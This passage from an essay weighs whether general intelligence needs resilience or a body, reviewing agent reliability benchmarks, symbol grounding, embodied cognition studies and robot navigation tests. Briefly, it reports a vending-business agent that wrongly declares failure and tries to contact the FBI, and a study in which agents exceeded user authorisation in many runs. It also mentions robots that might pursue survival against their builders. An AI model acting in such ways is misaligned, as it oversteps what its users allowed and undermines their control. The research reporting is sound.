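Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the proposal in software in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They trained a neural network to classify pictures of digits and clothes. Its classifications changed how fast its own artificial neurons learned, so a mistake could damage its ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which labels belonged to which pictures, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, especially when the changes were frequent. Nobody seems to have tested the full proposal on a soft robot.

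The software experiment suggests that self-regulation can help a system adapt, but not that a system needs it. Cully's robot adapted to losing a leg even though it had no need to protect its legs. An engineer who wants a more resilient machine can therefore choose among methods, and the case for vulnerability depends mostly on whether one thinks a machine must care about something to be intelligent.

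### The arithmetic of long tasks

Language-model agents rarely suffer physical damage, but they make mistakes, and a long task gives them many chances to do so. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and its chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. In general, with an error rate e, a share c of errors caught, and n steps, the chance of success is

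P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

The table gives the results for an error rate of 1%.

| Steps | No errors caught | 9 in 10 caught | 99 in 100 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

An agent that catches nine in ten of its errors can do a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. Making a tenth as many errors would have the same benefit, but may be much harder. A programmer who runs the tests after each change will catch many bugs that care alone would not have prevented.

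Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the version without recovery in 2023 to argue that models that write one token after another are doomed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions and draw a more hopeful conclusion. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the longest task that a model can complete with probability s has about

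H = ln s / ln p

steps. For a 50% chance of success, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, therefore makes the agent useful for much longer jobs.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate actually rises as the task goes on.

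### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In one experiment, models received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

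The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, whereas people usually improve at a repetitive task with practice. The decline was possibly because the input kept getting longer, or because the models were repeating their own mistakes, since a network trained to predict text tends to continue a text in the way it began. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models became. Very large models handled a long record without errors well, but they still got worse when it contained many.

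Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This shows resistance to earlier mistakes rather than recovery from them, because the test counted only whether the latest addition was correct, and the models' written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

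Reasoning models could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate was about one in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, so simple slips are probably no longer the main obstacle for leading agents. Real work is harder in other ways, because an agent may not discover a mistake until much later.

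### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a simulated business that was easy to run for a day but hard to keep running for months. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day in fees, ordered stock by email, set prices and collected the takings. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes. Each model had five attempts.

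Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In its shortest run, the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and failed to stock the machine. A person would probably have checked the delivery date. The agent wrongly concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the daily fee continued to leave its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

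Every model had runs that derailed in ways like these, and few recovered. The failures did not tend to start when the agent's visible history filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that lack of memory caused them. An agent that has formed a false belief interprets later events in light of it, which may make the belief harder to correct than an arithmetic error.

Later versions of the test are harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that agents now have to run the machine for a simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, which developed the test, estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than the top models earn. In a competitive version in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending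 competition* (2026). This balance can't be compared directly with the $63,000 estimate because rival machines were taking some of the customers.

*AutoVend* (2026) has a single agent supply 20 machines from a shared warehouse and charges it for each restocking visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a program that manages stock by fixed rules. Scores depend on business skill as well as resilience, so a low score does not show that an agent derailed. Still, the result shows that the agents' greater flexibility does not always help much when the job is to do something sensible every day.

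### Consistency and robustness

An average score hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or fails at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted each task five times, in customer service and in general research. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is

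C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task has a consistency of 1 on that task, and one that succeeds half the time has a consistency of 0. Two agents with the same 60% success rate can therefore differ greatly in consistency. One that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that solves each task 60% of the time scores 0.04. The first is much easier to use, because people can learn which tasks to give it.

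Consistency was low and had improved little, even though the newer models were much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can approach a problem in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured robustness by comparing accuracy before and after they changed the conditions. Most models did nearly as well when tools failed with a probability of 20%, or when the format of the data changed. Many had more trouble when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, although the newest models were generally somewhat better. Tool failures may be easier to handle because they return an error message, whereas an agent that misunderstands an instruction gets no sign that something is wrong.

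Agents can also be too persistent. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that met ordinary errors, such as missing files, behaved unsafely in about 65% of runs, often by exceeding what the user had authorised. Sometimes the right response to an obstacle is to stop and report it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) accordingly recommends that test reports give separate figures for how often an agent recovers and how long it takes to reach safety, rather than combining them into one score.

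More recent models look much more consistent on some tasks. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September on 21 programming tasks, three times each. It succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts. Three of the five failures were on the one task it never solved, and it succeeded in 97% of its attempts at the other 20. On Rabanser's measure, its consistency would be at least 0.91. This score is somewhat inflated, because with only three attempts per task, even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.33 on average.

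The leading agents still fail at other tasks. On Google's benchmark for building Android apps, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a pass rate of 28% in September, although its attempts were on average 82% complete. This is about the gap one would expect if each task had six or seven independent parts and the agent got each part right 82% of the time. The agent does most of the work correctly but does not find and fix enough of what remains.

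### Whether resilience is part of intelligence

The Homeland Security definition covers physical resilience, which has little to do with intelligence. A person with brittle bones can be as intelligent as anyone else, and a computer does not become more intelligent when it is moved into a bunker. Maruyama includes physical resilience because an AGI must survive, so its inclusion is justified only if that argument holds.

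Some kinds of resilience, such as recovering from one's own mistakes, do belong to general intelligence, but mostly because they are forms of reasoning and learning, which are already on the list. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a gap in it, and Wiles repaired it the following year with help from Richard Taylor. Mathematicians consider finding and repairing gaps part of reasoning well. Bongard's robot adapted to damage by choosing informative experiments and drawing conclusions from them, which is induction applied to its own body.

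Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability ensures resilience only in a perfect agent, and that agents with equal accuracy can still differ in reliability. This is right about present agents but understates the connection between accuracy and reliability. An agent with 95% accuracy must score at least 0.81 on their consistency measure, however its failures are distributed, whereas the minimum at 60% accuracy is 0.04. Higher accuracy therefore raises the minimum consistency an agent can have on a given set of tasks, although it may still be inconsistent on harder ones.

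The strongest claim is the practical one, that an agent needs resilience to do useful work. An agent that couldn't correct its mistakes would have to make fewer than one in 1,400 steps to have an even chance of completing a 1,000-step task. People make mistakes far more often than that in most kinds of work, and they finish long projects because they catch many of them. Even an agent that never made mistakes would have to cope when a supplier delivered late or a website changed.

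For this purpose, it does not matter whether the resilience belongs to the model or to the harness. Rescue by the harness counts for less when judging whether the model itself is intelligent, because a reasoner that could never tell when its own argument had gone wrong would lack part of logical competence. Reasoning models can do this to some extent, most reliably when a test or proof checker flags the error and least reliably when they have to suspect it themselves, as with the delivery that had not arrived.

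## The arguments that intelligence needs a body

Language models are far more intelligent than the walking robots that adapted to losing part of a leg, but they have no bodies, and some researchers think this limits how intelligent they can become. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that "without embodiment, AGI cannot emerge". Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, list four problems that developers must solve before language models can reach human-level intelligence: embodiment, symbol grounding, causality and memory.

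"Embodiment" means different things in these arguments. Tan and Jaiswal accept a virtual body in a simulated world, so a video-game character could qualify. Mumuni and Mumuni use the term "embodied sentience", which includes the ability to feel sensations, so a robot that felt nothing would not qualify. No existing robot meets the standard in Bruiger's *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (2021), which requires a system to maintain itself and depend on its environment, so that what happens there matters to it.

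Much of Tan and Jaiswal's case is about what would convince people. Because there is no generally accepted test for AGI, they expect most researchers to hold out until a robot copes with everyday life for a long time without special arrangements. They may be right, but a system can have an ability before it convinces anyone that it does. They also point out, correctly, that general-purpose robots need to understand their bodies and surroundings, but this supports only the practical claim that some work requires a body. Other authors have tried to support a stronger claim.

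### Meaning and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass Chinese characters into the room, and the person follows the rules to choose characters to pass back. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) describes the result as a perfect Chinese conversation in which nobody in the room knows Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer that manipulates symbols by following rules does not understand them either.

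In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into a problem that might be solved, the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the meaning of symbols could be "intrinsic to the system" and not just "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters the learner cannot read.

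*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the comparison precise by treating a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to the words it helps to define. If a dictionary defines "big" as "not small" and "small" as "not big", a reader who knows only "not" can't learn either word from it. If somebody shows them a few small things, they can work out "big", and then any word whose definition uses it. Every complete dictionary contains circular definitions like these, so a reader must learn some words from outside it. Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues calculated in 2016 that about 1% of a dictionary's words, if well chosen, are enough to define the rest.

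Harnad proposed that the senses give these first words their meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he uses two kinds of representation. An iconic representation is a copy of what reaches the senses, which lets us tell one horse from another. A categorical representation keeps only the features that horses share, which lets us recognise a new one. Once "horse" and "stripes" have meaning, we can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen one.

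Applied to language models, the argument runs:

1. Symbols that a system connects only to other symbols have no meaning for that system.
2. To give them meaning, the system must connect some of them to things in the world through its senses and actions.
3. A model trained only on text has learned only how symbols relate to other symbols.
4. Such a model therefore understands nothing, however well it writes.

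If general intelligence includes understanding, such a model cannot be generally intelligent. This would follow from what the term means, so better performance could not change it.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known illustration in 2020. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the speakers after cutting the cable. It manages small talk, but then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with only some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help, because it does not know what bears and sticks are.

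Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice in such a case. The octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model learns from the writing of a large part of humanity, including much about bears. Bender and Koller could still argue that the model does not understand its own advice. But they meant the example to show that a lack of grounding would become apparent in a new situation, and it is not apparent in current models' replies to the bear message.

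Premise 3 is also out of date for many models, which now take in images and sound. Nobody has shown that this is enough for understanding, but it gives a model the kind of input Harnad thought was missing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) adds that Harnad posed the problem only for symbolic AI and hoped to solve it by adding neural networks. A camera would also provide visual input without limbs, so the argument supports a need for perception much more than a need for a body that moves.

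In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) rejects premise 2. He argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think but cannot sense anything. One example comes from Uriah Kriegel, who imagined a woman called Zoe who has no sensory experience and does mathematics. In Chalmers's view, her thoughts are about something because of the role they play in her reasoning. The simplest case is the word "and". Anyone who infers both A and B from "A and B", and "A and B" from the two together, understands the word, and sensory experience could add nothing to that understanding. Chalmers holds that such thoughts can be true or false like any others, though he notes that some philosophers would deny that pure thinkers think.

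This is convincing for logic and arithmetic. It is harder to see how reasoning alone could give Zoe the idea of a horse, and a general intelligence has to deal with such things too. Some evidence comes from a 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, which found that people born blind reason about colour much as sighted people do. For example, both groups expect two lumps of the same natural substance to be more likely than two cars to match in colour. The blind participants had learned this largely through language. Their case shows that a person can do without one kind of direct experience, but they had other senses, so it doesn't show that a system can do without experience altogether.

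The grounding argument makes it plausible that words must connect to the world somewhere, but it does not show that every speaker must make the connection first-hand. A speaker who has never seen a horse may be able to connect the word to horses through what others have written, since people who write about horses have usually seen some.

### Whether people understand words with their bodies

Psychologists have looked for a closer connection between language and the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes a research programme that began on the fringe and has reached every area of cognitive science. Its researchers agree that comparing the brain to a computer leaves out ways the body matters to thinking, but some of their claims are incompatible.

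An influential claim is that we understand words by partly re-enacting what they describe. Reading "kick" activates parts of the brain that control the legs. Critics reply that this activity may be a consequence of understanding the word. Hearing "kick" may make us think of moving a leg, just as "bachelor" may make us think of an untidy flat, although untidiness is not part of the word's meaning.

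Behavioural experiments seemed to offer better evidence. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense. People answered by pressing a button, which required moving a hand either towards or away from the body. They responded faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as a movement towards the body after "Art handed you the pen". This difference, called the action–sentence compatibility effect, was 155 milliseconds in an experiment with 35 people, or nearly 9% of the average response time.

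Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tried to repeat the result in 18 laboratories. Glenberg took part too. They published their methods and analysis plan in advance, and decided that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter. They recruited 1,492 people and kept 1,278 after excluding those who were left-handed, made too many errors or did not know English well enough. The measure was how long people took to lift their finger from the starting key. The average times in milliseconds for the native English speakers were:

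| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the body | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

When sentence and movement matched, the average was (1,928 + 1,942) / 2 = 1,935. When they did not match, it was (1,929 + 1,941) / 2, which is also 1,935. No reliable effect appeared in any laboratory's results or in the combined analysis.

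*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023), again with Glenberg as a co-author, defends a weaker version, in which the effect is small and depends on timing. In an earlier meta-analysis, matching sped people up when they responded soon after the sentence and slowed them down after a longer delay. Körner and colleagues suggest that matching sped up some participants in the 18 laboratories and slowed down others, so the effects cancelled out, and they point to two peaks in the data. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it requires the two groups to balance almost exactly in laboratory after laboratory.

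They also describe an experiment in which people learned invented words from definitions alone. A "mende" was an implanted head for some participants and a mechanical foot for others. When they later read about scratching a mende, the first group responded faster with upward movements and the second with downward ones. The effect was again small. If it is real, a word learned purely through language can acquire a connection to bodily movement, at least when the learner already has a body.

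Other explanations of the original effect don't require people to re-enact the whole sentence. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that the sentences tend to end with words such as "to you" or "to Andy", which could suggest a direction on their own. Researchers are still testing whether movement plays a role. Solana (2026) reports preliminary evidence that people who moved their feet chose more abstract interpretations of sentences about feet, but only after a 15-second delay.

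Morey and colleagues warn against treating their result as a refutation of embodied cognition, because brain imaging and other kinds of experiment provide separate evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a common compromise, in which thinking relies mainly on abstract symbols and re-enactment plays a supporting part. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza obtained a result that fits this compromise well. Five people born without fully developed arms, who could never have re-enacted most hand and arm movements, recognised and anticipated other people's movements as well as anyone else.

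Re-enactment can help people understand. Körner and colleagues report that young children understood stories much better when they acted them out with toys, and that children who then practised imagining the movements also did better on new stories without toys. But even if all human understanding involved the body, that would not show that AGI needs one unless nothing can understand in any other way.

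The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson come closer to a general claim when they argue that we build abstract concepts from bodily ones by metaphor, as when we explain an election as a race. They think the basic concepts come from having a particular kind of body, so that we have the concept "up" because we stand upright, and a spherical creature would not have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this can't be tested, because nobody has such a creature to study. If Lakoff and Johnson are right, a machine without a human body might have different concepts from ours, but it could still be intelligent.

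### Work that a body can take over from a brain

A body can also make thinking unnecessary. Shakey, a robot that Stanford researchers built between 1966 and 1972, moved blocks by taking a picture, making a symbolic description of the room, planning each step, and only then acting. Some tasks took it days. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the symbolic description was the problem and built robots without one.

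His robot Allen had three layers of behaviour, which worked as follows:

- **Avoid** made the robot stop and turn when its sensors detected an obstacle.
- **Wander** sent it off in a random direction.
- **Explore** steered it towards a chosen target.

The layers ran all the time and could override each other. If Allen was wandering and came to a chair, Avoid took over until the way was clear, and Explore could suppress Wander to keep the robot on course. Allen had no map. Its sensors detected any change in the room as it happened, so it could "use the world as its own model", in Brooks's phrase. Robots built this way crossed cluttered rooms and collected drink cans, and the approach influenced the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

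In a walking machine, the mechanics of the legs can replace much of the control program. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope without a motor or a computer. While one leg supports the machine, the other swings forward like a pendulum, and its length and weight determine how long the swing takes. When its foot hits the ground, that leg takes the load and the first leg starts to swing. Each impact loses some energy, which the machine regains by moving downhill.

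Steven Collins and colleagues added small motors in 2005 so that machines of this type could walk on level ground. They compared walkers by

c = energy used / (weight × distance)

Their machine had a c of about 0.2, roughly the same as a person's. They estimated 3.2 for Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, which controlled its joints much more closely. A 50-kilogram robot weighs about 490 newtons, so it would need about 9,800 joules to walk 100 metres at the lower figure and 157,000 at the higher one.

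Some authors conclude that cognitive science should do without internal models and that the body is literally part of the mind. This would make a body necessary by definition, at least for minds like ours. But Asimo walked too, and could also climb stairs, with its computer doing the work that the mechanical walker's legs did. The comparison therefore shows that well-designed legs save effort, but it doesn't show that computation cannot replace them. The mechanical walker's legs also worked so well because engineers had calculated the right shape for them.

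The method also does not obviously extend to thinking about absent things, where a brain helps but good legs do not. The philosopher Mohan Matthen gives the example of an animal that knows the routes from A to B and from A to C, and uses them to work out how to get from B to C. While it is still at A, it cannot get the new route from its surroundings, so it seems to need an internal record of where the three places are. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call such tasks "representation-hungry" and include thoughts about unicorns and about what would have happened if one had acted differently.

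The argument from shared work therefore depends on what the system is used for. It gives strong reasons to design a robot's body and its controller together, but a system that proves theorems or writes programs has no physical task, such as walking, that a body could share.

### Learning by moving about

Intelligence might need a body to develop, even if an adult could manage without much of one. On this view, common sense begins with thousands of hours of pushing, dropping and climbing on things. We learn that cups break and chairs support us by acting and seeing what happens, and language later builds on this knowledge. Tan and Jaiswal give the example of a ripe banana, where any explanation of why its colour means it is safe to eat eventually depends on somebody having eaten one.

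In the classic 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and brought them into the light in pairs for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked around a small carousel with striped walls. The other sat in a basket that the carousel moved in the same way, so the two saw nearly the same things, but only the first could control what it saw by moving.

The kittens that had walked learned to put out their paws when a surface came towards them, but those that had ridden in the basket did not. When Held and Hein placed the kittens between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one under glass, the walkers always stepped down on the shallow side, while the riders went to either side. The kittens seem to have needed both visual experience and the chance to learn how their own movements changed what they saw.

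There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The tests measured whether kittens could guide their movements by sight, so a kitten that could perceive depth may have failed because it had not learned to use what it saw. The basket may also have given the passive kittens little of interest to watch. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens which could not walk around still learned to avoid the deep side if they had watched toy cars racing. Held and Hein's passive kittens behaved normally after two days of running free in a lighted room, so the lack of early practice had done no lasting damage.

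Human babies, similarly, usually become wary of heights only after some weeks of crawling, and Joseph Campos and colleagues found that babies who had moved around in wheeled walkers became wary earlier. Movement speeds up some kinds of learning. To find out whether general intelligence requires movement, one has to look at people who have hardly been able to move since birth.

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles but leaves the brain largely unaffected. Many children who have it never walk. In 2002, James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer found that toddlers with the disease were as good as other children at searching for hidden objects, a skill that psychologists had often thought depends on crawling and walking. In the same year, Arpad von Gontard and colleagues reported that 96 children and teenagers with the disease had an average IQ of about 110, compared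 with 107 for their healthy siblings and 104 for an unrelated group.

These results don't fit well with the idea that intelligence develops in proportion to how much a child moves. But most of the children could use their hands to some extent, and all of them could see, hear and feel. They could also get other people to act for them, by asking for a toy or looking at it. Children with the most severe form of the disease, who can move very little, have done worse on some later tests. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from lack of movement, since they also have trouble breathing and often miss school.

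A more general argument for the importance of action is that it can separate causes from mere correlations. A barometer falls before a storm, and someone who only watches might suppose that the falling needle brings the rain. Pushing the needle down by hand would show that it doesn't. A passive observer has to find this out another way, most easily by reading about what happened when others tried it. Science depends on such reports, because hardly anyone repeats the experiments behind what they believe about atoms or vaccines.

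If the argument succeeded, it would show that a learner needs a body to acquire intelligence. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim, that acting for oneself makes many things easier to learn and that children can make up for a great deal of missing movement. It provides little information about a learner that has never had any senses or movement, since no such child exists. Tests of language models can help show whether text and pictures can replace the experience of sensing and moving.

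### Organisms that build their own hardware

Jaeger argues that even a robot that learned by moving about would lack the kind of body that matters. This argument is separate from the one about goals, although both start from the living cell. It goes as follows:

1. In an organism, the symbolic and the physical parts continually produce each other.
2. In a computer, engineers keep the two apart, so that the same program can run on many machines.
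3. Symbols have meaning only for a system that joins them to the physical world through its own organisation.
4. Giving a program a robot body adds sensors and motors but leaves the program and the machine separate.

It follows that the program in the robot understands no more than it did on a server.

The first premise depends on how a cell uses its genes. Groups of three letters in DNA stand for particular amino acids, so DNA is symbolic, like a written code. To read a gene, the cell needs enzymes, which it makes by reading other genes. The resulting protein folds through the chemistry of the cell, without explicit instructions in the DNA. It is as if the data on a computer's disk built the device that reads the disk, with the laws of physics determining what the data left out.

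A program has no such control over its hardware. A robot's software moves an arm by sending numbers to a motor through an interface, and people have decided what the numbers mean. Jaeger concludes that this applies to any program on an ordinary computer, regardless of its size or sensors.

The argument depends most on its third premise, and cochlear implants are a problem for that premise. The implants let many deaf people hear by turning sound into electrical pulses in the inner ear. Engineers designed the electrodes and wrote the rules for converting the sound, so the connection comes from outside the listener's own organisation. Yet children born deaf can learn to understand speech through an implant, so a connection that other people built can carry meaning. Jaeger could answer that the child is still a living thing. But the argument would then depend on whether only living things can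 have goals and meanings of their own, rather than on the separation between signal and body.

It is also unclear what the cell's organisation contributes to intelligence in particular. Kidney and yeast cells make their own enzymes just as brain cells do. The brain is distinguished by how its cells signal to one another, and Jaeger does not show that the same signalling would stop working as thought if something else maintained the cells.

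If the premises were true, having a self-producing body would be part of what "understanding" means, and so necessary for general intelligence in Jaeger's sense. This would not rule out every machine. Jaeger allows that a program might one day produce its own hardware to suit its own goals, and sees a tiny first step in neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells and do not separate memory from processing. Such a program would also need materials that can rearrange themselves far more freely than any we have. Jaeger thinks AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

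Bruiger adds that an organism's cells maintain themselves, whereas even a self-repairing robot might be made of parts that cannot. Such bodies evolved through the deaths of countless unsuccessful ones, and developing robots the same way would be extremely wasteful. If it worked, the robots would pursue their own survival, possibly against their builders' wishes. So engineers who want a useful tool have little reason to aim for this kind of embodiment, even if they could achieve it.

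In *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots*, Morasso (2026) stresses the importance of the body but has no doubt that present AI models, which don't have one, are intelligent. Morasso favours neuromorphic hardware for some of the same reasons as Jaeger. In Morasso's view, present models lack a reliable sense of right and wrong, which people acquire by growing up in vulnerable bodies among other people. Such an upbringing may help people become considerate, but many people who have it turn out cruel, so a body would not be enough to make a robot trustworthy.

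## What language models know and do in the physical world

Unlike any child, the first large language models learned without senses or movement, from text alone. If understanding a physical thing requires having seen or handled it, these models should have large gaps in their knowledge of physical things. Researchers have looked for these gaps in what models know about words and places and, more recently, in how models control robots.

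### Comparing a model's concepts with people's

Psychologists publish large tables, called norms, of how people rate words. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses and by moving each of five parts of the body. A researcher can give a language model the same instructions and calculate how closely its ratings correlate with the human averages.

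*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 4,442 words with four models from 2022 and 2023. It also used the Glasgow norms, in which 829 people rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, familiarity and how easily they bring an image to mind.

Agreement on a single rating can hide differences between whole concepts. Hong Kong Polytechnic University explains that "pasta" and "roses" may get similar scores for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles in appearance and taste. The researchers therefore also considered several ratings at once and tested whether the same words lie close together for people and for the model. The comparison is demanding because 4,442 words form nearly 9.9 million pairs.

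The models' ratings matched people's best on qualities that have little to do with the senses or movement, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. Both sets of norms were online before the models were trained, so the models may have copied some of the ratings. But copying cannot explain why they did worst on movement, since the movement ratings were online too.

The gap probably exists because writers leave out what readers already know. For example, people write "black sheep" more often than "white sheep" because most sheep are white and nobody needs to say so. Facts about which muscles we use to sit down or open a jar are even more obvious to anyone with a body, so they appear in text even less.

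GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, were closer to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text alone. This suggests that images help, but GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer and better in general. But in 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to judge from written descriptions how similar two colours, sounds or tastes were, and found that GPT-4's training on images gave it no particular advantage on the visual comparisons. The models' judgements still reproduced the colour wheel, on which violet is next to red, although the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum. Text evidently contains a good deal of information about how colours look to people.

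A basic limitation of the rating tests is that their questions are about how strongly "you" experience something, and a model without a body can only estimate what people would answer. A model that estimates poorly has learned less about human experience, but it may still give good advice on opening a jar.

### What people born blind know about appearances

Like language models trained only on text, people born blind must learn about appearances without seeing them. They reason about colour much as sighted people do, but know less about particular colours. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed closely about size and disagreed most about colour.

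This is surprising if blind people learn about appearances mainly from descriptions, because colour is the easiest of these features to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people infer much of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a creature is a bird can infer that it has feathers and a beak, but not whether it is pink.

We would not call a person less intelligent for not knowing the colour of a flamingo, so a gap in a model's knowledge of colours or smells is weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence. But the comparison does not extend to movement, where the models in Xu's experiment differed most from people. A person born blind has walked, climbed and carried things all their life, and can use that experience to understand what others tell them about things they cannot see.

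### Maps inside a model

A model's answers show only what it can express, so researchers also look for knowledge in its internal workings. When a model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that estimates some fact about the world from these numbers, such as the latitude of a city from its name:

latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

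Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations. The researchers fit the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b using the latitudes of some cities, then test the formula on others.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) shows that Llama 2, a model trained only on text, acquired a rough map of the world. Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the largest version's internal activations accounted for about 91% of the variation among places not used for fitting.

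Patterns in text help explain where the map came from. Texts about neighbouring cities tend to mention the same things, and in 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used patterns of words in newspapers to estimate the relative positions of the 50 largest American cities. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes became less accurate when whole countries were held back from their training data, so some of the accuracy probably came from the probes learning where each country is and placing its cities nearby.

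A probe can also find information that the model never uses. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested more directly whether a model can use spatial information. They gave GPT-3 small text grids, each with one marked cell and a word for its position, such as "left", and then asked it to name positions in new grids. The largest version did well after a few dozen examples. It also coped when the researchers rotated all the directions by the same amount, so that it could not rely on how people normally use the words. A model can therefore connect words about space to a simple layout it has never seen, which is a small part of what proponents of the grounding argument say a text-only model cannot do.

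### Keeping track of a robot's position

Knowing where the world's cities are does not help a robot work out which way it is facing. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could navigate with a simulated four-legged robot. A separate controller moved the legs, so the model only had to use the camera images to choose a speed and direction. The eleven tasks included finding a red sphere behind obstacles, getting through a maze, and walking back to the start after all the markers on the route had disappeared. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100.

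The models' main problem was losing track of the robot's position and heading. A compass reading in degrees helped all of them, but colouring the image to show distance hardly helped. Longer reasoning also made little difference for most models. If a model starts with the wrong position for the robot, valid deductions will not correct the error.

In one task, a model saw a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write down every movement in advance, without a camera. Most models failed at first and succeeded after a few practice runs. For a longer course, Berman and colleagues report results for two Claude models. Neither completed a run, even after twenty practice attempts. They had learned one sequence of movements rather than how to plan a route from a map.

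The mistakes were easier to understand on a real robot. Grok 4.1 Fast headed for its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a small bin, judged it to be safely to the left, and walked into it. No model managed one lap of the office corridors, which most people can do in a building they have never visited. The models usually failed because they turned too early or too late and then could not identify which corridor they were in.

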